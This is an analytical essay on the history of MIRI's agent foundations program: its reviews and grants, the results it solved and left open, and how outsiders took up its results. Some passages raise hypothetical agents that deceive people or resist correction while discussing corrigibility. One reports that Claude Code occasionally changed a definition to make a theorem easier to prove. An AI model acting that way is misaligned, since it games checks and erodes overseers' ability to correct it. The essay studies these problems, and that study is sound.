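| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Actual reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unenthusiastic |
| Unbounded delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | Negative |
| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, including the advisors' |
| Theorem proving | 25% | 65% | 10% | Very favourable |

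MIRI (2016) said the reviews mostly matched these predictions, which Soares had made with low confidence. He correctly predicted the general tone and the complaint that the paper on delays ignored standard simplifications. But he had given the one clear success only a 10 percent chance, and had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delays incorrect.

MIRI had also predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, bad reviews would be weak evidence against the work. But the reviewer of the theorem-proving paper was impressed by the paper itself, so work from an unusual research program could still get a favourable review.

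### Soares's replies and Yudkowsky's simple cores

Soares accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that the proof about delays was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor published clarifications confirming that the quantities in question depend only on earlier observations. He also agreed that neither of the two papers on logical uncertainty was particularly compelling on its own. He was interested that the obvious methods for respecting logical relationships and for learning frequencies did not fit together, and that trying to combine them had led to logical induction.

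Soares defended the work on other points. A reviewer had asked why the paper on delays did not use a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with smaller total errors. Soares replied that this method fails on the paper's own example of growing groups of coin predictions.

Another reviewer wanted natural examples where *Inductive Coherence* does better than earlier methods. Soares conceded that the paper lacked them and offered one. Peano Arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and some earlier methods treat them as independent. If each had a 99 percent chance of being true, the chance that the first 1,000 were all true would be about 0.004 percent, and the chance for all of them would be zero. Such a method therefore cannot be used to work out what follows if Peano Arithmetic is true. Soares also said that a "doubly exponential" running time mainly meant "computable" to him,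 which was progress because earlier theories of ideal prediction were not computable.

Soares traced the remaining disagreement to two questions that a review of a mathematical paper could not settle. He was more pessimistic than the advisors about aligning very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people build first.

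Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, questioned whether research should be judged by its difficulty. In comments that Soares published with his replies, Yudkowsky predicted that the techniques people can use in a safe AI "will probably have very simple cores". Such a core might take three paragraphs to explain and would seem obvious to a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years. On this view, a difficult proof is often a sign that researchers are still confused.

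Yudkowsky's example was the problem of building an AI that is indifferent to being switched off. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal failed completely, but Yudkowsky still considered it progress, because anyone who knew of it would recognize that the problem was open. This is a fair reply to the estimates of how quickly a student could do the work, but it does not answer the reviewers who doubted that the results were important, since many obvious ideas are not useful.

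### How much the 2016 reviews can show

The reviews are good evidence that several qualified computer scientists did not see the two precursor papers as achievements. They provide little evidence about the four best-known results, because nobody reviewed three of them and only Christiano and Dewey assessed the fourth. Both had worked with MIRI before, so they don't count as outsiders.

The choice of papers probably also made MIRI's work look weaker. Soares had regarded the two precursors as a single result, interesting mainly in combination, but different people reviewed each one. He gave the grain of truth paper at least a 40 percent chance of a good outside review, more than he gave any paper the reviewers read. But MIRI itself had presented the precursors as noteworthy.

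All four advisors either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. This leaning matters more for their doubts about relevance than for the outside reviewers' technical objections, which readers can check against the papers.

### The 2017 grant

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, 2.5 times as much per year as before. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that the grant was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget, provided it could raise the other half elsewhere.

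One reason for the increase was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but said that this person was interested in AI safety and that the field generally regarded them as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. The other reason was that it had since made more grants in AI safety, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

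After the review, Open Philanthropy was still "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research", based on the balance of its advisors' opinions, but it now thought there was a much stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". When it made a further grant of about $2.65 million in 2019, Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

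### Dewey's argument from the lack of advocates

Earlier in 2017, Dewey had explained his own doubts in an essay on what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", which includes decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. He estimated a roughly 20 percent chance that this research would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if it matured while people did little other alignment work, and about a 10 percent chance after taking other approaches into account. He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

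One of his reasons was that he knew of no case where a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. AIXI was the obvious candidate, but he had heard only that two accomplished researchers found it a useful source of inspiration.

His other main reason was that few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work. He would have expected a reasonable number of them to recognize good basic science, even if its style was unfamiliar. MIRI's position outside academia could explain some of the lack of interest, but researchers had taken up other problems that MIRI promoted, such as how to specify human values and how to keep AI systems correctable.

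Dewey also gave MIRI's decision theory as a counterexample. He was fairly sure it was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers advocated it, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. He thought this case differed from MIRI's other work because a few philosophers who had seriously examined the decision theory thought well of it, while he knew of no similar support from AI researchers for the other work. The favourable review of logical induction later that year provided some such support, but only from one person and for one result.

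Even at 10 percent, Dewey wanted some of this research to continue, because other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether he was wrong.

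## Does solving idealized problems quickly show that the program is tractable?

Dewey judged agent foundations partly by who supported it. Its researchers could instead cite old problems that they had solved within a few years of taking them up. In his 2016 replies to the reviewers, Soares wrote that MIRI's most interesting findings came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches". MIRI deliberately chose questions that suited no established field, hoping that some deep problems would not be especially hard.

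Soares's examples were logical induction, the two results in game theory, and a new rule for making decisions. Agents that follow this rule earn more than those that follow causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem, and more than those that follow evidential decision theory in medical versions, where a harmless habit is only a symptom of a disease. Soares called the problem of extending probability theory to unfinished calculations "surprisingly tractable".

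He did not set this out as a formal argument, but an argument for the tractability of the whole program needs four premises:

1. The problems were open, and few people were working on them.
2. A small group solved several of them within a few years.
3. The unsolved problems are of the same kind.
4. Solutions to idealized problems lead to usable ones.

The first two describe what had happened by 2016, and predicting anything from that also requires the other two. Soares hoped that MIRI's mathematical intuitions would become easier to judge as it built up a record of solving problems or failing to, and ten years later that record exists.

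### How fast the solutions came

| Problem | Posed | Solved | Authors | Left for later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating safely with programs that aren't copies | 1988 | 2014 | 6 | Programs that always halt |
| The same with limited proof searches | 2014 | 2016 | 1 | A gap in the proof, repaired in 2026 |
| A grain of truth for a large class of strategies | 1993 | 2015–2016 | 4 | Players who know the game, covered in 2024 |
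| Reasonable probabilities for unproved statements | By 1950 | 2016 | 5 | Guarantees for any particular day |
| Limiting how hard an agent optimizes | 2014 | 2015 | 1 | Where to get the trusted distribution |

The problems were open, three of them for more than twenty years, but not all had been neglected. Soares and Fallenstein traced work on probabilities for logical statements back to 1955, and cited four other researchers or groups who had worked on it since 2003. So "quickly" has to mean soon after MIRI took the problems up. MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, and all the solutions in the table appeared within about three years of that.

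Only twelve people wrote the papers behind these solutions. Jessica Taylor was an author of three of the four best-known results, and Benya Fallenstein of two. Author counts leave out some contributors, though. Demski was not an author of the logical induction paper, but Garrabrant's history of the result mentions him repeatedly.

So the second premise is broadly right, though several of the solutions were partial or needed repairs. It is less clear whether the speed shows that the program is tractable. One reviewer thought a graduate student could derive the main results on delayed predictions in a day or two. That doesn't count against tractability, which is how much progress a given amount of effort produces. But people solve the easiest problems first, so early success predicts more success only if there are many other unusual lines of research that nobody has tried.

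### The success rate depends on the list

The table starts from results that became well known because they succeeded, and any list made this way has a success rate of 100 percent. A fairer test starts from problems that somebody wrote down in advance.

The 2014 agenda named fourteen technical problems. Logical induction largely answers two of them: how a limited reasoner should treat possibilities that it hasn't yet found to be contradictory, and what probabilities it should start with. Quantilization partly addresses a third, how to give an agent an incentive to have little impact. Reflective oracles are relevant to a fourth, how an agent should predict a world that contains it. None of the famous results settles any of the other ten.

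This count is crude because the problems overlap and differ greatly in size. It also misses one clear success, the grain of truth problem, which was not on the list. But Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems partly because they expected to make progress on them, which should have raised the success rate.

### The problems that stayed open

Three problems from the agenda show what has been difficult:

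| Problem | Later progress | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Logical counterfactuals:** what would follow if a program took an action that it doesn't take? | Agents that avoid the question by learning only from rewards they receive (2023) | A general way to tell right answers from wrong ones |
| **Trust in successors:** when can an agent trust one that is smarter than itself? | Theorems under strong assumptions (2013–2025) | A theorem for realistic agents with limited computing time |
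| **Corrigibility:** what kind of reasoning makes an agent accept correction? | A partial solution to the problem of the shutdown button | A precise definition |

In 2019, *Embedded Agency* still listed all three as major open problems, along with logical uncertainty. It described logical induction as "an early attempt", although Garrabrant was an author of both works.

Logical counterfactuals are hard partly because it is unclear what would count as success. If a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, a good theory should take into account that both will make the same choice. Soares and Fallenstein asked what the theory should imply if the opponent is written in another programming language, or makes the same choice only 98 percent of the time. Experiments can't settle this, because a deterministic program never takes the other action.

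People do have test cases, such as an agent that should obviously take $10 rather than $5. *Embedded Agency* points out that this is easy to see from the outside, where one can imagine replacing the agent with a different one. The agent itself can't view the problem this way. Demski and Garrabrant considered the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals, but thought this would still leave unexplained how people make decisions.

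The fixed-point arguments behind most of the famous results don't seem to help with the five-and-ten problem. They show that a consistent answer exists where self-reference could have led to a contradiction. In this problem, consistent answers are too easy to find, and always taking the $5 is one of them, so proving that one exists doesn't identify which is sensible.

Corrigibility has a similar difficulty. One obvious remedy is to penalize an agent for deceiving people, but an agent that wants to mislead them would then look for ways that fall outside the definition of deception. Another is to make the agent uncertain about what is right and let it learn from people, but it would still have reason to resist changes to how it learns, even if its method was faulty. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an agent with no incentive to deceive, but nobody had managed to define that precisely.

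*Our research agenda*, a web page on agent foundations, says that problems in the field typically lack well-defined criteria for success, so researchers have to find definitions that others will accept. The solved problems were mostly better specified. FairBot had to cooperate with programs unlike itself and never be exploited, and a solution to the grain of truth problem had to satisfy the condition of an existing theorem.

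Logical induction is the best evidence for the third premise, because Garrabrant and colleagues had to invent the criterion as well as satisfy it. But even they could test their criterion against a list of properties that people already wanted.

### Trust in successors, a harder case to classify

The problem of trust is closer to ordinary mathematics, because researchers can state theorems about it and weaken the assumptions one at a time. Löb's theorem is only one obstacle. An agent that avoids it by trusting its future self for no reason can put off a task forever, confident each day that it will do it later.

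The famous results helped only a little with the problem of trusting an agent whose actions one can't foresee. Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, explained that reflective oracles remove this difficulty by letting one agent foresee everything another will do. Sam Eisenstat had proved a limited theorem for agents based on logical induction, and Demski thought this area had the clearest open problems.

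But hardly anyone was working on them. Among those who had worked on the problem before, Demski knew of no one else who still did. According to *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, he mentored four people in early 2025, and two of them became his coauthors. That May, Payor (2025) suggested in *Working through a small tiling result* that an agent could get a basic form of trust by proving that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. Payor noted that someone had proposed the idea 13 years earlier. That gap suggests that slow progress on trust may be due more to the small number of researchers than to the difficulty of the problem.

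### From idealized solutions to usable ones

In the comments that Soares published with his replies, Yudkowsky said he expected people to first realize that the off-switch problem is open, then solve it for an agent with unlimited computing power, and "much later" find a version that works with the machine learning techniques of the day. He warned that actual gains in safety might take a long time.

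Most of the solved problems are still at the second step. One version of FairBot limits its proof search, but it would still have to check an impossibly large number of strings. The theorem-proving paper that the reviewers liked best came with working code, but when MIRI and its collaborators tried to take it further, Soares reported that progress was slow because the underlying proof system needed more development. Slow progress at this stage doesn't prove failure, since the same stage took 47 years in chess.

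Quantilization is the exception, because anyone with a language model can approximate it by drawing many samples. It was already the least idealized result, since it required only a trusted distribution and not unlimited computation.

Some idealized solutions may never become usable, however much effort people put into approximating them. *Embedded Agency* makes this point about AIXI. AIXI may help explain how a real agent learns, to the extent that the agent approximates ideal updating over a good list of hypotheses. But a real agent is also smaller than its world and can change its own code, which creates different problems that approximating AIXI doesn't solve.

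Demski had a similar worry about his own subject. He could imagine researchers completely solving the problem of trust for agents based on logical induction and still learning little about when people can trust AI. The theory mainly covers AI systems that trust one another and have exactly specified values, whereas people are unsure of their own values. The fourth premise therefore has the least support.

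### Is slow progress evidence of difficulty?

In December 2021 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gave himself a better than even chance of solving alignment in time. He planned to develop a general theory of agents that would cover bacteria, people, markets and AI systems. He thought MIRI's years of slow progress were weak evidence against his optimism because MIRI had mostly been asking different questions.

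His example was decision theory based on proofs, which nobody would use as a starting point for learning how a bacterium makes decisions. He likewise thought that a theory of agents that copy themselves should begin as a simple model of evolution that could be compared with real organisms. MIRI had instead studied proof systems that prove things about other proof systems.

Garrabrant disagreed. He divided MIRI's work into three periods (until 2013, from then until 2016, and from 2017 on), with almost entirely different people in each. He argued that all three groups had been studying agency in general, and that they used proof-based agents because those were the agents they could prove things about. He thought anyone interested only in a particular kind of AI would have rejected such agents as too unrealistic.

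They also disagreed about which results belong to a general theory. Wentworth regarded proof-based decision theory and the work on the grain of truth as useful examples for developing such a theory, but not as parts of it. He made an exception for the logical induction criterion, which he thought would probably apply even to a bacterium. He doubted, though, that it would add much to what older theorems already showed about bacteria. He thought *Embedded Agency* came closest to addressing the general theory.

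Garrabrant then suggested that Wentworth should be at least as discouraged by MIRI's record as if MIRI had pursued Wentworth's own goal for half as long. Garrabrant did not consider this a large adjustment, because MIRI had averaged only about four publicly visible agent foundations researchers over the previous decade. That makes about 40 years of one person's work, or 20 after halving. Wentworth agreed.

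The remaining disagreement was about self-reference. Garrabrant thought it might be central to agency, while Wentworth expected it to become much easier once people understood simpler agents. If Wentworth is right, MIRI took on self-reference before doing the work that would have made it easier.

Both assumed that progress had been slow, five years after Soares had called part of the program surprisingly tractable. Forty years of work is too little to show either that the remaining problems are very hard or that they will be as easy as the ones a dozen people solved by 2016. Wentworth expected the field to have a general roadmap and a set of tools within about five years, or around the end of 2026. In October 2026 people were still disputing whether questions about logical counterfactuals are well posed.

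### What MIRI said about its own progress

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new research directions, most of which it kept private. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that this project had "largely failed". MIRI had continued its agent foundations work separately and did not give it up in 2020, though people sometimes take the report as a verdict on that work. Soares was unsure whether the newer project had failed because of poor execution, a difficult subject or a mistaken theory. Slow progress in agent foundations could have any of these causes.

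In its January mission and strategy update, MIRI (2024) said more generally that people, including those at MIRI, had made little progress towards aligning smarter-than-human AI relative to what was needed. It also said that it had made no effort to expand its agent foundations team in 2021 and 2022.

In June 2024 MIRI announced that the team would leave and continue as independent researchers. It called some of the team's work "stellar", but Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

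These statements compare the speed of research with a deadline. In a late 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast put artificial general intelligence nine years away. A problem that takes thirty years to solve may be tractable by the usual standards of mathematics and still be no use to someone who needs the answer in nine. In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein were less concerned with dates and expected the research to help whether smarter-than-human systems arrived in ten years or in a hundred.

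One commenter on the January update thought MIRI was giving up too easily. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Progress can look impossible until someone finds the right concepts, as when physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. This is a good reason not to infer too much from slow progress. But if breakthroughs are that unpredictable, the quick successes of 2014 to 2016 are also a poor guide to the future.

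### What changes when proofs become cheap

By 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. This tests what had been holding agent foundations back. Progress should now become much faster if the obstacle was a shortage of proofs, but AI may help less if researchers lacked the right definitions.

Some of the open questions clearly call for proofs. Nobody knows whether a PrudentBot with limited proof searches cooperates with FairBot, how long two FairBots' proof searches must be for them to cooperate, or whether the reflective universal inductor is unique. Each question can be stated precisely, and AI systems have already done this sort of work on Critch's theorem, the proofs by Duclaux and colleagues, and Demski's recent decision-maker. In the last two cases, people decided what to define and which questions to ask.

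An unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, is an example of progress made by proving more about an existing definition. The strongest theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport assumes that an agent values its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew the best action. The note allows the agent's valuation to fall short of this by some amount ε, and argues that the agent can then expect to gain at most ε by modifying itself.

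The note applies the theory of boundedly rational inductive agents to argue that the average shortfall approaches zero as the agent learns. This would remove one of the least realistic assumptions. But the argument still needs either forced exploration or a further assumption about how the agent's choices in different situations are related. It also keeps the original definition of trust, so it can't show whether that definition is right.

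Asked whether his research needed philosophical or mathematical skill, Demski said he had several concrete goals that people could treat as mathematics problems. New theorems about trust would also require new ideas, which he thought would take philosophical skill. MIRI had made a similar point in 2020, writing that research is often "bottlenecked on our using the wrong lenses for thinking about problems".

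Quick proofs can still help researchers find good definitions, because they expose bad ones sooner. An AI system that looks for counterexamples like TrollBot and the rich trader could test many proposals in the time a person needs to test one. A definition that survived these tests would be more plausible, but it might still leave out something people care about.

AI systems may also propose definitions. But Soares and Fallenstein argued that it is risky to delegate a crucial task to AI before understanding exactly what the task is. Proofs are relatively safe to delegate because a program such as Lean can check every step, but no program can check whether a definition of corrigibility captures what people want from an AI system they may need to correct. The best evidence that AI has removed the bottleneck would be a definition of this kind that researchers other than its authors use to solve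 further problems.

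## Why outsiders extended some of the results and not others

People outside agent foundations have used ideas from all four of its best-known results, but they started late and did much more with some than with others. The table lists the known extensions and the longest gap between consecutive ones.

| Result | Insiders | Collaborators | Outsiders | Fields | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
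| Proof-based cooperation (2014) | Critch (2016, 2019) | Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022); Oesterheld (2022); Payor and Critch (2023) | Duclaux and colleagues (2026) | Logic, game theory, computer-checked proof | 3 years |
| Reflective oracles (2015) | Taylor and Fallenstein, with Leike (2016) | Wyeth and colleagues (2024) | Meulemans and colleagues (2025) | Game theory, theory of reinforcement learning | 8 years |
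| Logical induction (2016) | Kosoy (2017); Demski, with Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) | Demski and Berns (2026) | Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) | Forecasting, decision theory, prediction markets | 6 years |
| Quantilization (2015) | Kosoy (2018) | Everitt and colleagues (2017); Carey (2019) | *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) | Reinforcement learning | 3 years |

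It is debatable whether some of these researchers were outsiders. Everitt and colleagues thanked Jessica Taylor for comments, and Carey's *When to use quantilization* calls the original theory "Jessica's work", but neither fact proves that they had worked with MIRI. If they were outsiders, outsiders first extended quantilization within two years. If not, it took seven. Outsiders took eight years to extend logical induction, ten for reflective oracles and twelve for proof-based cooperation.

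The most substantial outside work came from Duclaux and colleagues and from Meulemans and colleagues, on the two results that had gone longest without any. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe their own main theorem as weak, and the 2022 paper on power-seeking treats quantilizers as one decision rule among several. Each of these judgments rests on a single paper, so another paper could change it.

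### Citations as evidence

The bibliography of Levine's 2026 survey is one small sample of citations. Of its 80 works, eight are about games between programs or between agents acting for someone else, including the FairBot paper and Critch's bounded theorem. One is the logical induction paper. None is about reflective oracles or quantilizers, although Levine gives an example of a misleading proxy, a content recommender that its designers judge by the time people spend on the platform.

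Total citation counts would poorly measure how much people built on each result. They would miss Sriraman and Block, who arrived at a quantilizer without mentioning Taylor, but would include the Google DeepMind report that cites Taylor and then argues against limiting optimization. Citation databases also often omit forum posts, where much of the work on decision theory appeared. Several results also have multiple versions. Garrabrant and colleagues released the full logical induction paper in 2016 and revised it until 2020, and a separate short version appeared in 2017, so its citations may be split between two entries.

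Even a correct citation count doesn't show whether someone used a theorem or only mentioned it. *Another view of quantilizers*, for example, helps readers understand quantilization by recasting it as an answer to Goodhart's law, but doesn't derive a new result from it.

### Six explanations

All four results addressed problems that an academic field already knew. Game theorists had studied programs that read each other's code since the 1980s and the grain of truth problem since 1993. Philosophers had written about logical omniscience for decades, and machine learning researchers knew that agents exploit faulty rewards. An existing field therefore isn't enough to explain why outsiders extended only some of the results. It may matter more whether a result answers the field's question in a form the field accepts. Game theorists ask whether strategies form an equilibrium, and the work on FairBot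 and reflective oracles answers that. Philosophers such as Pettigrew ask what a person should believe now, while logical induction only guarantees good beliefs in the long run.

**Small open problems.** Barasz and colleagues ended their 2014 paper with broad questions, such as what an optimal agent would be. Critch, Dennis and Russell's 2022 list included much narrower ones, such as what two particular programs do when they interact. Four years later, Duclaux and colleagues answered several of the narrower questions. This is good evidence that small problems help, but they aren't necessary, since Meulemans and colleagues set out to build a general theory of agents that predict themselves.

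Whether a result had a finite or computable version only partly explains whether outsiders extended it. Logical induction was computable from the start but has only one known outside extension. A team at Google built on reflective oracles, even though no program can compute their answers exactly. Computability did matter for proof-based cooperation, because Duclaux and colleagues built on Critch's bounded programs.

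Having a short or easy founding paper does not seem to explain which results outsiders extended. The original logical induction paper is difficult, and Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)*, meant to be read alongside it, explains a lot of the mathematics it takes for granted. But Garrabrant and colleagues published a 15-page version in 2017, and another seven years passed before the outside extension. Quantilization is much easier, since its main guarantee takes one line to prove, but that may have made outsiders less likely to build on it. Researchers who need such a simple method can invent it themselves, as Sriraman and Block apparently did.

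Outsiders may have extended some results because an author took the work elsewhere, which fits the two results with the most substantial outside work. Leike wrote about reflective oracles in a doctoral thesis and later joined Wyeth's paper. Hutter also joined that paper, then worked with Meulemans. Critch and Russell, a professor at Berkeley, wrote the 2022 list of problems that Duclaux and colleagues started from.

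But authors don't take all their results with them when they move. Critch also co-wrote the logical induction paper, but the 2022 list was about programs that read each other's code. Taylor worked on reflective oracles, logical induction and quantilization, but the 2024 paper with Wyeth was about reflective oracles. Christiano helped write both the FairBot and reflective oracles papers, then moved on to heuristic estimators, which extend neither. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extended logical induction without apparent help from its authors. Authors may continue working on whatever their new colleagues already find interesting, in which case the move is partly an effect of that interest and not its cause.

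One possible explanation is that AI systems made some of the questions practical. The timing fits, because the outside papers on cooperation and reflective oracles appeared in 2025 and 2026 and were written with real AI systems in mind. Quantilization is the clearest counterexample. Language models gave it a natural trusted distribution and made it easy to run, but people mostly rediscovered it instead of extending it.

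AI also reduced the work involved, as it did for Duclaux and colleagues. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, would use AI in a similar way for work that might include quantilizers and logical induction. The applicant, a mathematician, planned to leave most of the proofs to AI but write the definitions and theorem statements by hand, having seen Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. The project asked for $7,000 to $30,000 and had no bids. The applicant also admitted that the field seemed to need good definitions and conjectures more than proofs.

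With only four results and six possible explanations, it is easy to find a combination of explanations that fits. The best supported is that outsiders built most on a result when someone had introduced it to a field whose researchers already knew how to judge it. Neither condition is enough alone. Machine learning researchers could judge a quantilizer but didn't need anyone to introduce them to one, and Christiano moved between communities without introducing FairBot to outsiders.

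### Did the results share a method?

The four results do not share a single technique that outsiders could have learned in order to extend several of them at once. Three of the four rest on fixed points, but Garrabrant's *Fixed Point Discussion* (2018) divides fixed-point theorems into three groups that work very differently.

Topological theorems, such as Brouwer's and Kakutani's, prove that a fixed point exists without showing where it is. Logical inductors and reflective oracles depend on these theorems. There may be many fixed points and no principled way to choose among them, as with reflective oracles.

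Diagonal theorems build a fixed point by applying a function to itself. Suppose f is a function on program outputs, and g is a program that takes any program x, runs x on its own code and applies f to the result, so that g(x) = f(x(x)). Running g on itself gives g(g) = f(g(g)), so g(g) is a fixed point of f, provided the calculation stops. Quines, Gödel's theorem and Löb's theorem all use this trick, and FairBot relies on it through Löb's theorem.

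Iterative theorems involve finding a fixed point, a value that a rule leaves unchanged, by applying the rule repeatedly. For example, the rule "halve the number and add 1" takes 10 to 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, getting ever closer to the fixed point, 2. Garrabrant lists no use of these theorems in MIRI's work.

Mastering Löb's theorem does not teach someone how to prove that a logical inductor exists, because that proof uses a topological method. Game theorists already knew this method, since they use Kakutani's theorem to prove that Nash equilibria exist. Their familiarity with it may have made reflective oracles easier for them to accept, but it doesn't explain why outsiders responded differently to reflective oracles and logical induction, since both use the method.

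*Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* suggests another common approach, which is to imagine an adversary with limited power and ask how well a system does against it. Its example is quantilization, where the adversary chooses the hidden costs. FairBot's opponents and the traders in logical induction are also adversaries of this kind. However, this approach is widespread in computer science, and someone who knows it still has to work out which adversary to choose.

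### Training newcomers with exercises

In November 2018 Garrabrant tried to teach fixed points directly, through a forum sequence called *Fixed Points*. It contains about 30 exercises in three sets, one for each group of theorems, followed by examples of research that used the theorems. Most of the exercises require little more than introductory university mathematics.

The topological exercises start with a row of points coloured blue or green. If the left end is blue and the right end is green, the colour must change an odd number of times along the row, and therefore at least once. This fact leads to a fixed-point theorem for any continuous function f from the interval [0, 1] to itself. A point is blue if f moves it to the right and green if f moves it to the left. If f moves both ends, 0 is blue and 1 is green, so the colour changes somewhere between them. On finer and finer rows, the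 changes close in on a point that f doesn't move. Later exercises use three colours on a triangle to prove Brouwer's theorem in the plane.

Readers posted solutions, found mistakes in each other's proofs and generalized some of the exercises to more dimensions. But the later extensions are hard to trace to this training. Leike, Wyeth, Duclaux and their coauthors came to the subject in other ways.

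Kuhn's account of how scientists learn suggests one reason. He thought students learn an exemplar by working problems until they can see a new situation as similar to one they have already solved, as when a physicist treats a pendulum like a ball rolling down a slope. Garrabrant's exercises give practice in proving the theorems, but little practice in turning a question about agents into a fixed-point problem, which the famous results required. The 2022 list by Critch, Dennis and Russell is closer to the problems at the end of a physics chapter, with FairBot as the worked example. The reader has to decide how far the same argument applies to another pair of programs.

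### An open problem about a space of agents

The same sequence also included a research question, which attracted more newcomers. *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017) considers agents that each observe one other agent and then choose between two actions, possibly at random. An agent's policy gives the probability that it takes the first action, for each agent it might observe. The policy must be continuous, so the agent treats similar agents similarly. The question is whether there is a space of agents in which every continuous policy belongs to some agent and a small change to an agent changes its policy only slightly.

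Such a space would unite the two techniques behind the famous results, because the diagonal trick would then prove the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem. Let P(a, b) be the probability that agent a takes the action when it observes agent b, and let f be any continuous function from [0, 1] to itself. Consider the policy of taking the action with probability f(P(b, b)) on observing b. This policy is continuous, so some agent a must have it, and P(a, b) = f(P(b, b)) for every b. Setting b = a gives P(a, a) = f(P(a, a)), so P(a, a) is a fixed point of f.

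Sam Eisenstat had already ruled out a stronger version, in which agents and policies correspond one to one, continuously in both directions. Such a correspondence would make it possible to choose a fixed point for every function continuously, which is impossible. On the interval from 0 to 1, a function that moves every point slightly to the right, stopping at 1, has 1 as its only fixed point, while one that moves every point slightly to the left, stopping at 0, has only 0. These two functions can be arbitrarily close together, but their fixed points remain at opposite ends of the interval.

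Several readers tried to solve the original problem. One suggested a space made of infinitely many separate intervals, then found that the idea was wrong. McCallum announced a positive solution on the forum, where Alex Mennen pointed out a problem with it. McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, later argued that no space solves the problem if the space of policies has the standard kind of topology.

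The idea still partly works with two notions of closeness for the same set of agents, a finer one when they act and a coarser one when others observe them. McCallum added some further conditions and used this to derive Brouwer's theorem by a diagonal argument. The construction is far from usable on a computer, because each agent is an uncountably long sequence of zeros and ones.

This problem fit much of the small-problems explanation. It took one sentence to state, required no knowledge of MIRI's other work, and attracted people who could solve it. But the answer was mostly negative and left no obvious series of similar problems to give newcomers a reason to stay. The problem was also an attempt to connect the theorems behind FairBot, reflective oracles and logical induction, not an extension of those results.

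### Levine's invitation to mathematicians

Mathematicians could have taken up logical induction almost as soon as it appeared. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* introduced it to them on a blog in September 2016, starting from guesses that number theorists already make, such as the Cohen–Lenstra heuristics, which assign probabilities to statements about number fields. A session at the University of Cambridge also presented Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, using conjectures about prime numbers as examples. But the only outside extension came eight years later, from researchers designing a prediction market.

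Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, made a more systematic attempt in September 2026 with a survey organized by mathematical field, so that readers can turn straight to their own. Each main section explains why the subject matters for safety, presents at least one theorem and ends with at least one open problem. Levine hopes to recruit "civic" mathematicians, who choose problems partly for their benefit to society.

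Most of the section on logic and game theory is about programs that read each other's code. It states the FairBot theorem, which Levine found "deeply surprising", goes through the proof and ends with the problem of how long a bounded proof search must be. Logical induction gets a paragraph but no problem. The next section is about what an agent is. Reflective oracles would fit naturally there, but the section's open problem is about working out an agent's model of the world from its behaviour. That section also mentions a newer theory by Eisenstat about how an agent forms concepts, so Levine was not avoiding agent foundations in general.

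The survey also tests whether a shortage of small problems was holding outsiders back, because such problems are now easy to produce. In July 2026 an AI model, Claude Fable 5, wrote about 200 pages of them overnight while Levine slept. GPT-5.6 Sol checked whether they were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety, and those that passed became the basis of a public repository. Anyone can submit solutions, and Mario Brčić maintains a separate collection of Lean proofs that records verdicts on them. If the shortage was the main obstacle, outside extensions should now become much more common.

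The most notable result so far, the repair of Critch's proof, came from that check before publication. It improved an existing result but didn't bring in anyone new. By early December 2026, the survey had been out for less than three months, whereas outsiders usually took seven to twelve years.

Even a solution to the problem about proof length would be ambiguous evidence that the invitation had worked, because an AI model could find it without any mathematician learning the technique. Levine may also have chosen proof-based cooperation because it was already the easiest of the four results to extend. The evidence would be much stronger if a mathematician discovered the subject through the survey, solved one of its problems and then posed another that a colleague took up.
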